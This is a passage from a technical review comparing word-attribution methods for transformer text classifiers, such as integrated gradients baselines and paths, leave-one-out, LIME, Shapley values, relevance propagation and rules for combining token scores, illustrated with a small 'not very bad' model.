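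Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, avoided this ambiguity by using BERTAgent, a model with a single output. It builds on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing and achieving goals. They tested zero, mask, padding and average-embedding baselines on 4,735 texts: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and very short posts. The zero vector gave the output closest to 0 at nearly every length. Masks gave a steady but somewhat higher output, while padding and the average embedding gave high outputs for long texts.

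The study also used two common tests of word scores. Comprehensiveness is the change in output after deleting the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the change after deleting everything else. Good scores give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency values. With 300 steps, all four baselines did about equally well, though masks were slightly but consistently worse on both tests, and the difference was statistically significant. Errors on the completeness check were smallest for masks, slightly larger for zero vectors, and largest for padding and the average embedding. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector because it did well throughout.

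Enguehard found that masks worked much better than padding as a baseline. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, switching from padding to masks raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), from 0.227 to 0.405 for RoBERTa and from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT.

Both studies use RoBERTa, so the type of network alone cannot explain the conflict. The tests may explain part of it. Enguehard describes tests that mask the top words, which would favour scores that already measure each word against a mask. The code in Aghababaei (2025), *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers*, the master's thesis behind the BERTAgent study, deletes the words instead. But the tasks and training also differ, and neither study separates these causes. For a new classifier, it helps to run the model on a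 baseline as long as the text and to check whether the top words stay the same under a second baseline.

Neither study fairly tests averaging over real texts. The closest method they include is GradientShap, which Aghababaei describes as integrated gradients over several sampled baselines. It did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in both studies, but on BERTAgent it took only about a tenth of the time, which suggests that it computed far fewer gradients and gave a noisier estimate.

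### Paths that stay close to words

Even with a good baseline, the gradients along the rest of the path may be unreliable. BERT's vocabulary occupies about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, so nearly all of that space is empty. The point halfway between "bad" and the mask token is the average of two vectors, and there is no reason to expect a word there. All tokens move along the path together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the network receives a text made entirely of such averages. It was not trained on inputs like these, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it treats real text.

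Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure the problem by the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest word in the vocabulary. Their remedy, discretized integrated gradients, bends the path towards real words. It starts at the word's own embedding and works back to the baseline:

1. Take the 500 nearest neighbours of the current word as candidates.
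2. Choose one of them as the anchor. In each coordinate, the path may only move towards the baseline, so a candidate fits best if its coordinates lie between those of the current word and the baseline. The MaxCount rule picks the candidate with the most such coordinates, and the Greedy rule picks the one that needs the smallest correction.
3. Correct the anchor's remaining coordinates by replacing each with the current word's value, moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline. The corrected point joins the path.
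4. Continue the search from the anchor until the path has $m$ points.

Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (3, −1) and $m = 4$. The anchor's first coordinate, 3, lies between 4 and 0, so it stays. Its second coordinate, −1, does not lie between 2 and 0, so 1.5 replaces it. The path therefore passes through (3, 1.5), which is 2.5 away from the anchor and again does not correspond to a word. The method then computes the scores by multiplying the slope at each point by the distance to the next point and adding up the products.

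Sanyal and Ren impose the one-way rule so that this sum approximates the integral, but Enguehard points out that the rule is unnecessary for integrating along a path. The rule also helps by excluding paths that double back, like the one in Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample to the uniqueness claim.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method with a padding baseline on DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned separately on three sets of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). They report improvements in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT and BERT, the better of the two rules raised comprehensiveness by 0.05 to 0.14. For RoBERTa, the better rule made little difference on SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes and lowered comprehensiveness on IMDB from 0.226 to 0.198. Annotators also ranked the new highlights above those of ordinary integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility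 but not of faithfulness.

It is unclear whether closeness to words caused the improvement. On SST2, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT. But across the nine combinations, the correlation between this distance and the quality of the scores ranged from 1.00 to −0.68, and each correlation was calculated from only three methods. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary did nearly as well as careful searching. Sanyal and Ren measured performance by the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when the top words are replaced with padding; a lower value is better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, the change was −0.446 for ordinary integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best search.

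Adding steps increases the completeness error of discretized integrated gradients. Between 10 and 300 steps, it rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, while the error of ordinary integrated gradients fell from 8.1% to 0.7%. Each extra step adds another anchor to the path, which lengthens it instead of dividing it more finely. Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this lowered it from 4.9% to 1.9%.

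### The uniform variant

Sinha Roy and Kundu observe that successive anchors can end up far from both the word and the baseline. To keep the path close to the straight line between the two, their uniform variant first places evenly spaced points on that line, then looks for an anchor near each point and corrects it as before.

They tested it on BERT and DistilBERT with the same three review datasets, and on a BERT model that finds answers in a passage. On SST2, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.248 with integrated gradients, 0.301 with the discretized method and 0.389 with the uniform one. For BERT, the figures were 0.237, 0.293 and 0.293. On the question-answering task, the uniform method raised comprehensiveness for the start of the answer only from 0.732 to 0.742.

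The uniform variant also uses masks as its baseline, while the discretized method uses padding, so the two methods differ in both baseline and path. The SST2 figures for integrated gradients match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard closely followed their set-up and ran both older methods with both baselines, so the effect of the baseline can be separated from that of the path.

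| Comprehensiveness on SST2 | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Uniform discretized | mask | 0.389 | – | 0.293 |

Bending the path helps a little with a padding baseline, but with a mask baseline it lowers comprehensiveness by 0.06 to 0.14. The straight line also beats the uniform variant when the baseline is masks. The uniform figures come from a separate study, so small differences would mean little, but these gaps are fairly large. The improvement that Sinha Roy and Kundu report on SST2 therefore probably comes from the baseline, not the path.

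Their variant reduces the completeness error, though not to the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For DistilBERT on SST2, the median error was 25%, compared with 33% for the discretized method. For BERT on IMDB, it was 15%, compared with 110%.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard is more concerned about whole sentences than about single points. When every word moves at once, the intermediate embeddings may combine into a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding, keeping all other words fixed. Each word's baseline is therefore the original text with that word masked.

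This changes what the scores measure. Let $e_{ij}$ be entry $j$ of word $i$'s embedding, $\mu_j$ the same entry for the mask, and $x^{\setminus i}$ the text with word $i$ masked. Only word $i$ moves along the line $x(\alpha) = x^{\setminus i} + \alpha(x - x^{\setminus i})$, so completeness gives it the entire change in output:

$$S_i = \sum_j (e_{ij}-\mu_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x(\alpha)\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\,d\alpha = F(x) - F\big(x^{\setminus i}\big).$$

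The score is the output for the full text minus the output with the word masked. This is exactly the word's leave-one-out effect, which *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* calls occlusion, so computing it requires neither gradients nor a path. Enguehard then divides all scores in a text by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Enguehard states the equation, as a word-by-word form of completeness, but never mentions leave-one-out. Subtracting the model's output with a word masked from its output for the full sentence gives that word's score without any integration steps. For a sentence of 25 words, this takes 26 ordinary runs of the model, including one for the full sentence, while 50 steps per word require 1,250 gradient computations. The paper treats the running time as a major drawback, since scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT,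 and recommends fewer steps for long texts. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 lowered comprehensiveness on SST2 from 0.392 to 0.373, a loss that direct subtraction would have avoided.

The equation also implies that two identical words get equal scores in a two-word model whose output stays the same when the words swap places. If both words are $w$ and the mask is $\mu$, their scores are $F(w,w)-F(\mu,w)$ and $F(w,w)-F(w,\mu)$, which are equal because the order makes no difference. Enguehard incorrectly concludes that the scores would differ.

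In the small model, the sequential scores for "not very bad" are +4, −1 and +1, which add up to 4, although the output rises by only 1 from the empty text. Integrated gradients splits the +4 interaction between "not" and "bad", whereas the sequential method gives the full +4 to each word. The same overcounting can occur in real classifiers. For BERT on SST2, the sum of the sequential scores differed from the total change in output by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.304 for integrated gradients.

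With masks as the baseline for both methods, the sequential scores had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations of model and dataset. On SST2 the gain was 0.03 to 0.05, and the sequential scores reached 0.473 for DistilBERT. With padding instead of masks they reached 0.466, so the choice of token hardly matters when the other words stay in place. Some advantage is expected because the test and the sequential method both remove words, though the test removes the top words together and the method removes them one at a time.

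Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the same advantage on BERTAgent. They rejected discretized integrated gradients without testing it because it takes more computation and gives inconsistent results on RoBERTa, as Sanyal and Ren's figures confirm. They tested the sequential method with zero vectors instead of masks. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. Aghababaei judges the sequential method more favorably in the thesis, calling its scores the most accurate and faithful, particularly for short texts, but still prefers ordinary integrated gradients because it is faster.

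The sequential method took 4.66 seconds per short post, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients. Since these posts had at most 14 tokens, subtraction would have given the same scores without numerical error in at most 15 runs of the model. Integrated gradients used 50 steps in this timing, so the sequential method, which was rejected as too slow, could have been faster with subtraction.

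## Other methods that score single words

Integrated gradients gives "bad" a score of −0.5 in "not very bad". Other common methods give it +1, 0 or +0.5 on the same model with the same empty-text baseline.

| Method | "not" | "very" | "bad" | Sum | Cost for $d$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 4 | 1 | 1 | no meaning | 1 gradient |
| Gradient times input | +4 | −1 | +1 | 4 | 1 gradient |
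| Leave-one-out | +4 | −1 | +1 | 4 | $d+1$ runs |
| LIME, equal weights | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | often 1,000 runs or more |
| LIME, more weight on fuller texts | +2.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 2 | the same |
| Shapley values | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | $2^d$ runs, fewer with sampling |
| Relevance propagation | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 | 1 or 2 | 1 modified gradient |
| Integrated gradients | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |

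A run passes one text through the network. Computing a gradient takes one run plus a backward pass, which computes the slopes. Completeness requires the word scores to sum to 1.

### Slopes at the text itself

A gradient norm is the length of the vector of slopes for a token's embedding. If a token had only two slopes, 0.3 and −0.4, its norm would be 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also tested the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 0.7 here, and the average, which is −0.05 because the slopes partly cancel.

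The gradient norm measures how strongly the output responds to a small move of the embedding in the most effective direction. That direction may be unrelated to removing the word. In the small model, "bad" has a slope of +1 at the text "not very", so its gradient norm is 1 even though the word isn't there. Norms are never negative, so they can't show which class a word supports.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the embedding entry it belongs to and adds up the products:

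$$s_t = \sum_j e_{tj}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{tj}}.$$

Gradient × input estimates how far the output would fall if a token's embedding shrank to zero while the gradient stayed the same. It is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. In a linear model, the scores add up to the change in output. But in the "not very bad" example they add up to 4, because each interaction is counted in full for both words.

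### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the model's output drops when that word is removed, so it needs no gradients. Sequential integrated gradients computes the same scores indirectly. For the small model's logit on "not very bad", leave-one-out gives the same scores as gradient times input because the logit changes at a constant rate as one word fades out and the others stay. The probability of "positive" doesn't change at a constant rate, so leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.684 while gradient times input gives it 0.786. The probability for the full phrase is only 0.731, so removing a word could not lower it by 0.786.

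*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that leave-one-out takes too much computation to be practical for modern deep models. This is a problem with long documents and large models, but for a short review, leave-one-out takes less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps. Leave-one-out also requires choosing how to remove a word. The paper stops the model from attending to the token, which leaves the other words in their positions, whereas deleting the token shifts every later word.

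Leave-one-out misses the effect of redundant words. Suppose a classifier lowers the logit by 3 if a review contains "dull" or "boring", and no further if it contains both. In a review with both words, removing either one leaves the logit unchanged, so each scores 0 even though together they lower the logit by 3.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results:

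1. Make copies of the text with random subsets of its tokens hidden.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi(z)$ that is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. Find the linear model that best predicts the classifier's outputs from which tokens are present, and use its coefficients as scores.

If $z_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is present and 0 when it is hidden, the last step minimises

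$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

often with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or few. Bastings and colleagues used 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies per text, and hid tokens by masking them, replacing them with the unknown token or deleting them.

The phrase in the small model has only eight possible copies, so we can use them all. With equal weights, the scores are the coefficients +2, −0.5 and −0.5, and the constant $w_0$ is −0.75. The scores add up to 1, but the linear model fits poorly, predicting 0.25 for the full phrase when the true logit is 1. If the weight halves with each hidden word, the scores become +2.67, −0.67 and 0. As more of the weight goes to nearly complete texts, the scores approach those of leave-one-out.

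The sign of the score for "bad" therefore depends on the weighting function, which users of LIME software may never look at. Scores can also vary between runs on the same text, because each run randomly samples different copies of it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. For a text classifier, the players are the words. The method adds them to an empty text one at a time and scores each word by the resulting change in the classifier's output. A word's Shapley value is the average of its scores over all possible orders.

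| Order of arrival | "not" | "very" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, bad | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| not, bad, very | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| very, not, bad | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| very, bad, not | +4 | 0 | −3 |
| bad, not, very | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| bad, very, not | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| average | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the averages do too. A word's leave-one-out score is the change it causes when it is added last. In the example with "dull" and "boring", whichever of the two is added first gets the whole −3, so averaging over the orders gives each word a Shapley value of −1.5.

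If $N$ is the set of all $d$ words and $F(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Shapley proved that only this way of dividing credit among the words satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Integrated gradients can also satisfy these four properties because Shapley's proof covers functions that depend only on which words are present, whereas integrated gradients also uses the outputs for embeddings between the baseline and the input.

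Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values with the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_2$ is always three times as large as $x_1$, so the minimum is always $x_1$. Only $x_1$ has a nonzero slope, and integrated gradients gives it the full change of 1. With Shapley values, changing the first input has no effect because the other is still 0, and changing the second raises the minimum to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input one half.

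Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Giving $x_1$ all the credit makes sense if it is the bottleneck, as does an equal split if both inputs are necessary. But integrated gradients is unstable near ties. At (1, 1.01) it gives all the credit to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it gives all the credit to $x_2$, while the Shapley values stay at one half each.

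Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ on "not very bad". They agree on the logit because both methods divide each product in it evenly among the words. On the probability, the Shapley values are +0.355, −0.062 and −0.062, while the integrated gradients scores are +0.477, −0.119 and −0.127.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of words, which means about 34 million runs for 25 tokens. Sampling random orders avoids this at about 25 runs per order. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes another shortcut called KernelSHAP. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but forces it to be exact for the empty and the full text and weights a partial text with $k$ of its $d$ words by

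$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

With these weights and all possible subsets of the words, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For three words, every partial text gets a weight of 1/3. For 25 words, a text with one word left gets a weight of 0.04 and a text with 12 words left gets about 0.00000003, so texts with only one word left and nearly complete texts count most. In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the subsets, so its scores are approximate.

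Despite its name, GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients rather than estimating these values. With a single baseline of (0, 0), it would therefore give all the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ to $x_1$.

Shapley values also don't specify what replaces an absent word. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes fixed or randomly drawn replacements from replacements that fit the words still present. Fixed replacements can create texts unlike any the model has seen. Replacements that fit the remaining words avoid this, but they can give a word credit for what it reveals about its neighbours, even if the classifier ignores the word itself. Sarpong and Commey advise authors to state which version they use.

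### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the embeddings. Under its basic rule, each unit passes its share, called relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

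A unit with a relevance of 4 that sums contributions of 3 and −1 thus passes on 6 and −2. Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input times a modified gradient, which takes only one backward pass to compute.

LRP was designed for image classifiers, and adapting it to transformers (the type of network that BERT and most language models use) took longer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied the method to translation models but computed scores only for the attention components, not for the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also skipped parts of each layer.

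Attention is the difficult part because it multiplies weights by values, and the network computes both from the text. In each layer, attention updates a token's vector with a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one for each token. A rule for dividing relevance among the terms of a sum doesn't determine how to divide it between a weight and the value it multiplies. CP-LRP (2022) treats the weights as fixed and passes all relevance to the values. AttnLRP (2024) gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them.

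The equal split makes the scores depend on how the calculation is written. You et al. show this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4).

The small model has the same problem. When it is written as $-2b - vb + 4nb$, the scores are +2 for "not" and −0.5 each for "very" and "bad", the same as with integrated gradients. The same function can also be written as $b(-2 - v + 4n)$. Both factors equal 1 for the full phrase, so "bad" and the bracket receive 0.5 each. The bracket's 0.5 then divides into −1 for the constant, −0.5 for "very" and +2 for "not". The score for "bad" is now positive, and the word scores add up to 2 instead of the model's output of 1 because the constant receives −1. Treating the bracket as fixed, as CP-LRP does with attention weights, would give "bad" the full 1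 and "not" nothing.

A table in Sarpong and Commey lists LRP with standard rules as implementation-invariant, but these calculations contradict that. You et al. also tested this property on two image networks that differed only in the order of their multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. The problem may also affect the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which automates LRP for any architecture by following the software's record of the operations in a run. That record depends on how the programmer wrote the calculation.

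Completeness is uncertain for AttnLRP as well. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies its rules to a model that handles text and images, and states that no relevance appears or disappears on the way back. But if $Z_i$ are the numbers that enter the softmax and $A_i$ the attention weights that come out, AttnLRP's softmax rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

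When every $Z_i$ is 0, the rule passes back no relevance, however much arrives. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to logit differences to study errors of large language models. The paper acknowledges that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, but says it uses the method because the scores are more faithful than those of the alternatives. Comparing the sum of the scores with the output shows whether they add up.

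A study by You and colleagues compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews. The figures are average correlations within a text.

| Correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP's scores come closest to those of leave-one-out. You et al. attribute this to CP-LRP skipping the softmax, which avoids errors. On IMDB, however, CP-LRP is only negligibly closer than AttnLRP. Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for ranking words. Removing words in AttnLRP's order separated important from unimportant words better than removing them in leave-one-out's order, probably because leave-one-out scores redundant words too low.

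The near-zero figures for integrated gradients are surprising, since its correlation with leave-one-out on "not very bad" is 0.92. The baseline, the path through unfamiliar embeddings, or the processing could explain part of this. You et al. rescaled the scores for each text to add up to 1. If they did this by dividing by the total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of every score in that text.

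### Attention weights

Attention weights are convenient to use as word scores because software can read them from a single run, but they measure how heavily a layer weights each token's value vector, not how that vector affects the output. A weight of 0.6 on "not" doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the logit, and it stays the same whichever class is being explained. The weights are never negative, and for each token that a layer updates they add up to 1, whatever the classifier's output is.

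Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input tokens. You et al. object that this still leaves out the value vectors and the parts of each layer outside attention.

### How far the methods disagree on real text

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares six methods on a DistilBERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kamp and colleagues trained the model with ten random seeds, kept the version whose scores varied least, and scored 9,842 sentence pairs. They first looked at each method's top four tokens, because human annotators had marked about four words per pair as important.

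The methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a faster variant that works with nested groups of tokens), the plain gradient, "Integrated Gradient", and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. The standard formula for integrated gradients already multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, so "Integrated Gradient" is probably only the average gradient, and the version multiplied by the input is probably the standard method. The plain gradient never gave a negative score, so it is presumably a form of gradient norm.

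Each method favoured certain classes of words. Punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, but not for the other methods. Kamp and colleagues attribute this pattern to the methods, because nearly every input has two full stops and they think the classifier is very unlikely to use them as a shortcut. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since a full stop can affect the network's calculations without predicting a label. LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient favoured much the same word classes as the annotators. The multiplied version of integrated gradients fell roughly between the two groups.

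The methods disagreed most clearly within short noun phrases such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 determiner-noun phrases that several methods had selected. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, but gradient times input picked the determiner in 899 of those. A noun can have a large gradient and still score zero on gradient times input. For example, a noun with the embedding (4, 3) and the slopes (3, −4) has a gradient norm of 5, but its gradient times input is 12 − 12 = 0.

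Kamp and colleagues measured agreement between methods by selecting the tokens that scored above both neighbours and above the text's average, so the number of selected tokens varied. Their measure is 0.5 when two methods have no tokens in common and 1 when their choices are identical. The average over all pairs of methods was 0.61, so two methods shared only about 22% of the tokens that either had selected. When they counted whole phrases, so that "the" and "ships" matched if they were in the same phrase, agreement rose to 0.69, or about 38%.

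Chance explains much of this rise. Kamp and colleagues compared the averages with random selections of four tokens, which scored 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. But their flexible rule selected about seven tokens for some methods, and larger selections overlap more by chance. When they shuffled each method's scores, chance agreement was 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. Gradient times input and the unmultiplied version of integrated gradients agreed with every other method at barely above this level, and sometimes below it. The two methods that agreed most reached 0.78 for tokens and 0.82 for phrases.

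Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, rates integrated gradients more favourably, concluding that it is more reliable than KernelSHAP and attention rollout after applying all three to a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", KernelSHAP gave noisier scores that changed with its settings, and attention rollout often favoured punctuation and the marker at the start of the text. However, the study is qualitative, and Kancharla judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

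Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share assumptions, such as the baseline and the way of removing words. The example "not very bad" supports this, because the scores for "bad" in the opening table range from −0.5 to +1 even though the model is fully known and every score is correct by its own definition.

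## Adding word scores into phrase scores

Integrated gradients gives "very" and "bad" a score of −0.5 each in "not very bad", so adding the scores gives −1 for "very bad". In BERT, each word score itself combines the scores of the word's tokens, and each token score combines 768 coordinate scores. Papers use several different rules for combining these scores.

### Sums, means, maxima and norms

Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into three pieces, which score −0.5, −0.4 and +0.1.

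| Rule | Score of the word | Keeps the sign? | Keeps completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.8 | yes | yes |
| Mean | −0.27 | yes | no |
| Maximum | +0.1 | not reliably | no |
| L2 norm | 0.65 | no | no |

The L2 norm is the length of the vector of scores, so it is never negative. Taking the maximum makes a word that mostly counts against the class look like weak evidence for it.

Averaging scores over a token's embedding coordinates doesn't change how the tokens rank, because every BERT-base token has 768 coordinates and the mean is always the sum divided by 768. Multiplying by 768 restores completeness. But words differ in their number of pieces, and phrases in their number of words, so averaging over pieces or words can change the ranking. For example, a word with three pieces that score +0.3 each has a sum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.3. A one-piece word that scores +0.6 ranks below it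 by the sum but above it by the mean.

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) averages the scores of "ai", "lm" and "ents" to decide whether to highlight "ailments". *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to predict the words people would mark, takes the maximum of the pieces' scores instead. Taking the maximum favours words with many pieces, because each extra piece is another chance of a high score. Mihaila uses the scores only to pick the most important words, so the loss of completeness matters little. Mihaila also acknowledges that token scores may miss the meaning of expressions such as "not bad".

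The L2 norm is most often used on coordinate scores. *XU-RS* ranks tokens by the norm but checks completeness with the signed sum. A less obvious weakness of the norm is that it depends on the coordinate system. Suppose an embedding with two coordinates moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the average slopes are 1 and −1. The coordinate scores are +1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is 1.41. If the embedding space is rotated by 45 degrees and the next layer undoes the rotation, the classifier's output for every text stays the same. But the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the slopes become 0 and −1.41. Both coordinate scores are then 0, so the norm falls from 1.41 to 0 while the sum stays at 0.

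### Mean against L2 norm in five languages

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the mean and the L2 norm over coordinates. They fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R on English sentence pairs for the same three-way task that Kamp and colleagues used. Their main test assumes that a faithful method gives similar scores to a text and its translation. They scored English texts and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, matched the words with an alignment program, and calculated the rank correlation between the matched scores. If an English word had several counterparts, they added the counterparts' scores, so "8pm" was compared with the total for the German "20" and "Uhr".

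They also measured comprehensiveness on the English texts. For plausibility, they used BERT models trained on a similar English dataset and measured how highly the scores ranked the words human annotators had marked. This measure, mean average precision, is 1 if all the marked words rank above all the others. The table shows the results for the score of the predicted class, and higher is better in every column.

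| Method and rule | Agreement across languages | Comprehensiveness | Match with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.304 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.65 |
| Absolute gradient, mean | 0.57 | 0.308 | 0.65 |
| Absolute gradient, L2 | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.65 |

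Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the L2 norm gives more faithful and more plausible scores than the mean for most methods. However, switching from the mean to the norm both removes the sign and stops positive and negative coordinates from cancelling. They don't report the absolute value of the mean, which would have separated these effects. For the absolute gradient, which has no negative coordinates, the mean and the norm give almost the same results.

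The agreement across languages may also have little to do with the prediction. One of the methods compared, layer activation, uses the values in one layer of the network, which are the same whichever class is being explained. With the L2 norm it reached 0.70, higher than integrated gradients. So a score can agree well across languages by reflecting word properties that stay the same in translation, such as whether a word is a noun or an article.

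The mean may have done poorly partly because the model predicted different labels for a text and its translation. The signed scores then explain different classes, so they should differ. When Zaman and Belinkov instead explained the loss for the correct label, which is the same in every language, the gap narrowed but remained large, with agreement for integrated gradients at 0.24 using the mean and 0.56 using the norm.

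Comprehensiveness barely differed between the rules, and no rule consistently had the best sufficiency. For the loss, integrated gradients had a sufficiency of 0.231 with the mean and 0.280 with the norm, where lower is better. The study covers only one task and two types of network. It supports using the norm to rank tokens by importance in either direction, but a phrase score meant to show the direction has to start from signed sums.

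### What a summed score means

We can measure the effect of "very bad" in the small model in two ways. Adding it to an empty text lowers the logit from 0 to −3. Removing it from "not very bad" lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so it contributes +1 there. The sum of its word scores, −1, is halfway between −3 and +1.

| Phrase | Alone | Effect in the full text | Sum of word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very bad" | −3 | +1 | −1 |
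| "not very" | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| "not very bad" | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Let $I_S$ be the part of the output that depends only on the words in a phrase $S$, and let $C_S$ be the interactions between words in the phrase and words outside it. The phrase alone is worth $I_S$, and removing it from the text takes away $I_S + C_S$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split each two-way interaction equally between its words, so the word scores in the phrase add up to

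$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = I_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_S.$$

For "very bad", $I_S$ is −3 and $C_S$ is +4, which comes from "not" reversing "bad". Half of the +4 goes to "not", so the score for "very bad" is −3 + 2 = −1.

A phrase's sum can therefore be negative even when removing the phrase would lower the output, as with "very bad" here. The sum also doesn't measure what the phrase would do alone. When phrases divide a text without overlapping, their scores add up to the total change in output. In this text, −1 for "very bad" and +2 for "not" add up to +1, whereas the effects of removing them, +1 and +4, add up to +5. Scores for overlapping phrases can't be added this way, since adding "not very" and "very bad" would count the score for "very" twice.

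The sum of a phrase's word scores is exactly halfway between the phrase's contribution alone and its contribution in the full text only when every interaction is between two words. The probability of "positive" is a curved function of the logit, so all three words interact. Measured on the probability, "very bad" contributes −0.453 alone and +0.231 in the full text. The midpoint is −0.111, but the phrase's integrated-gradients scores add up to −0.246.

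### When three words interact

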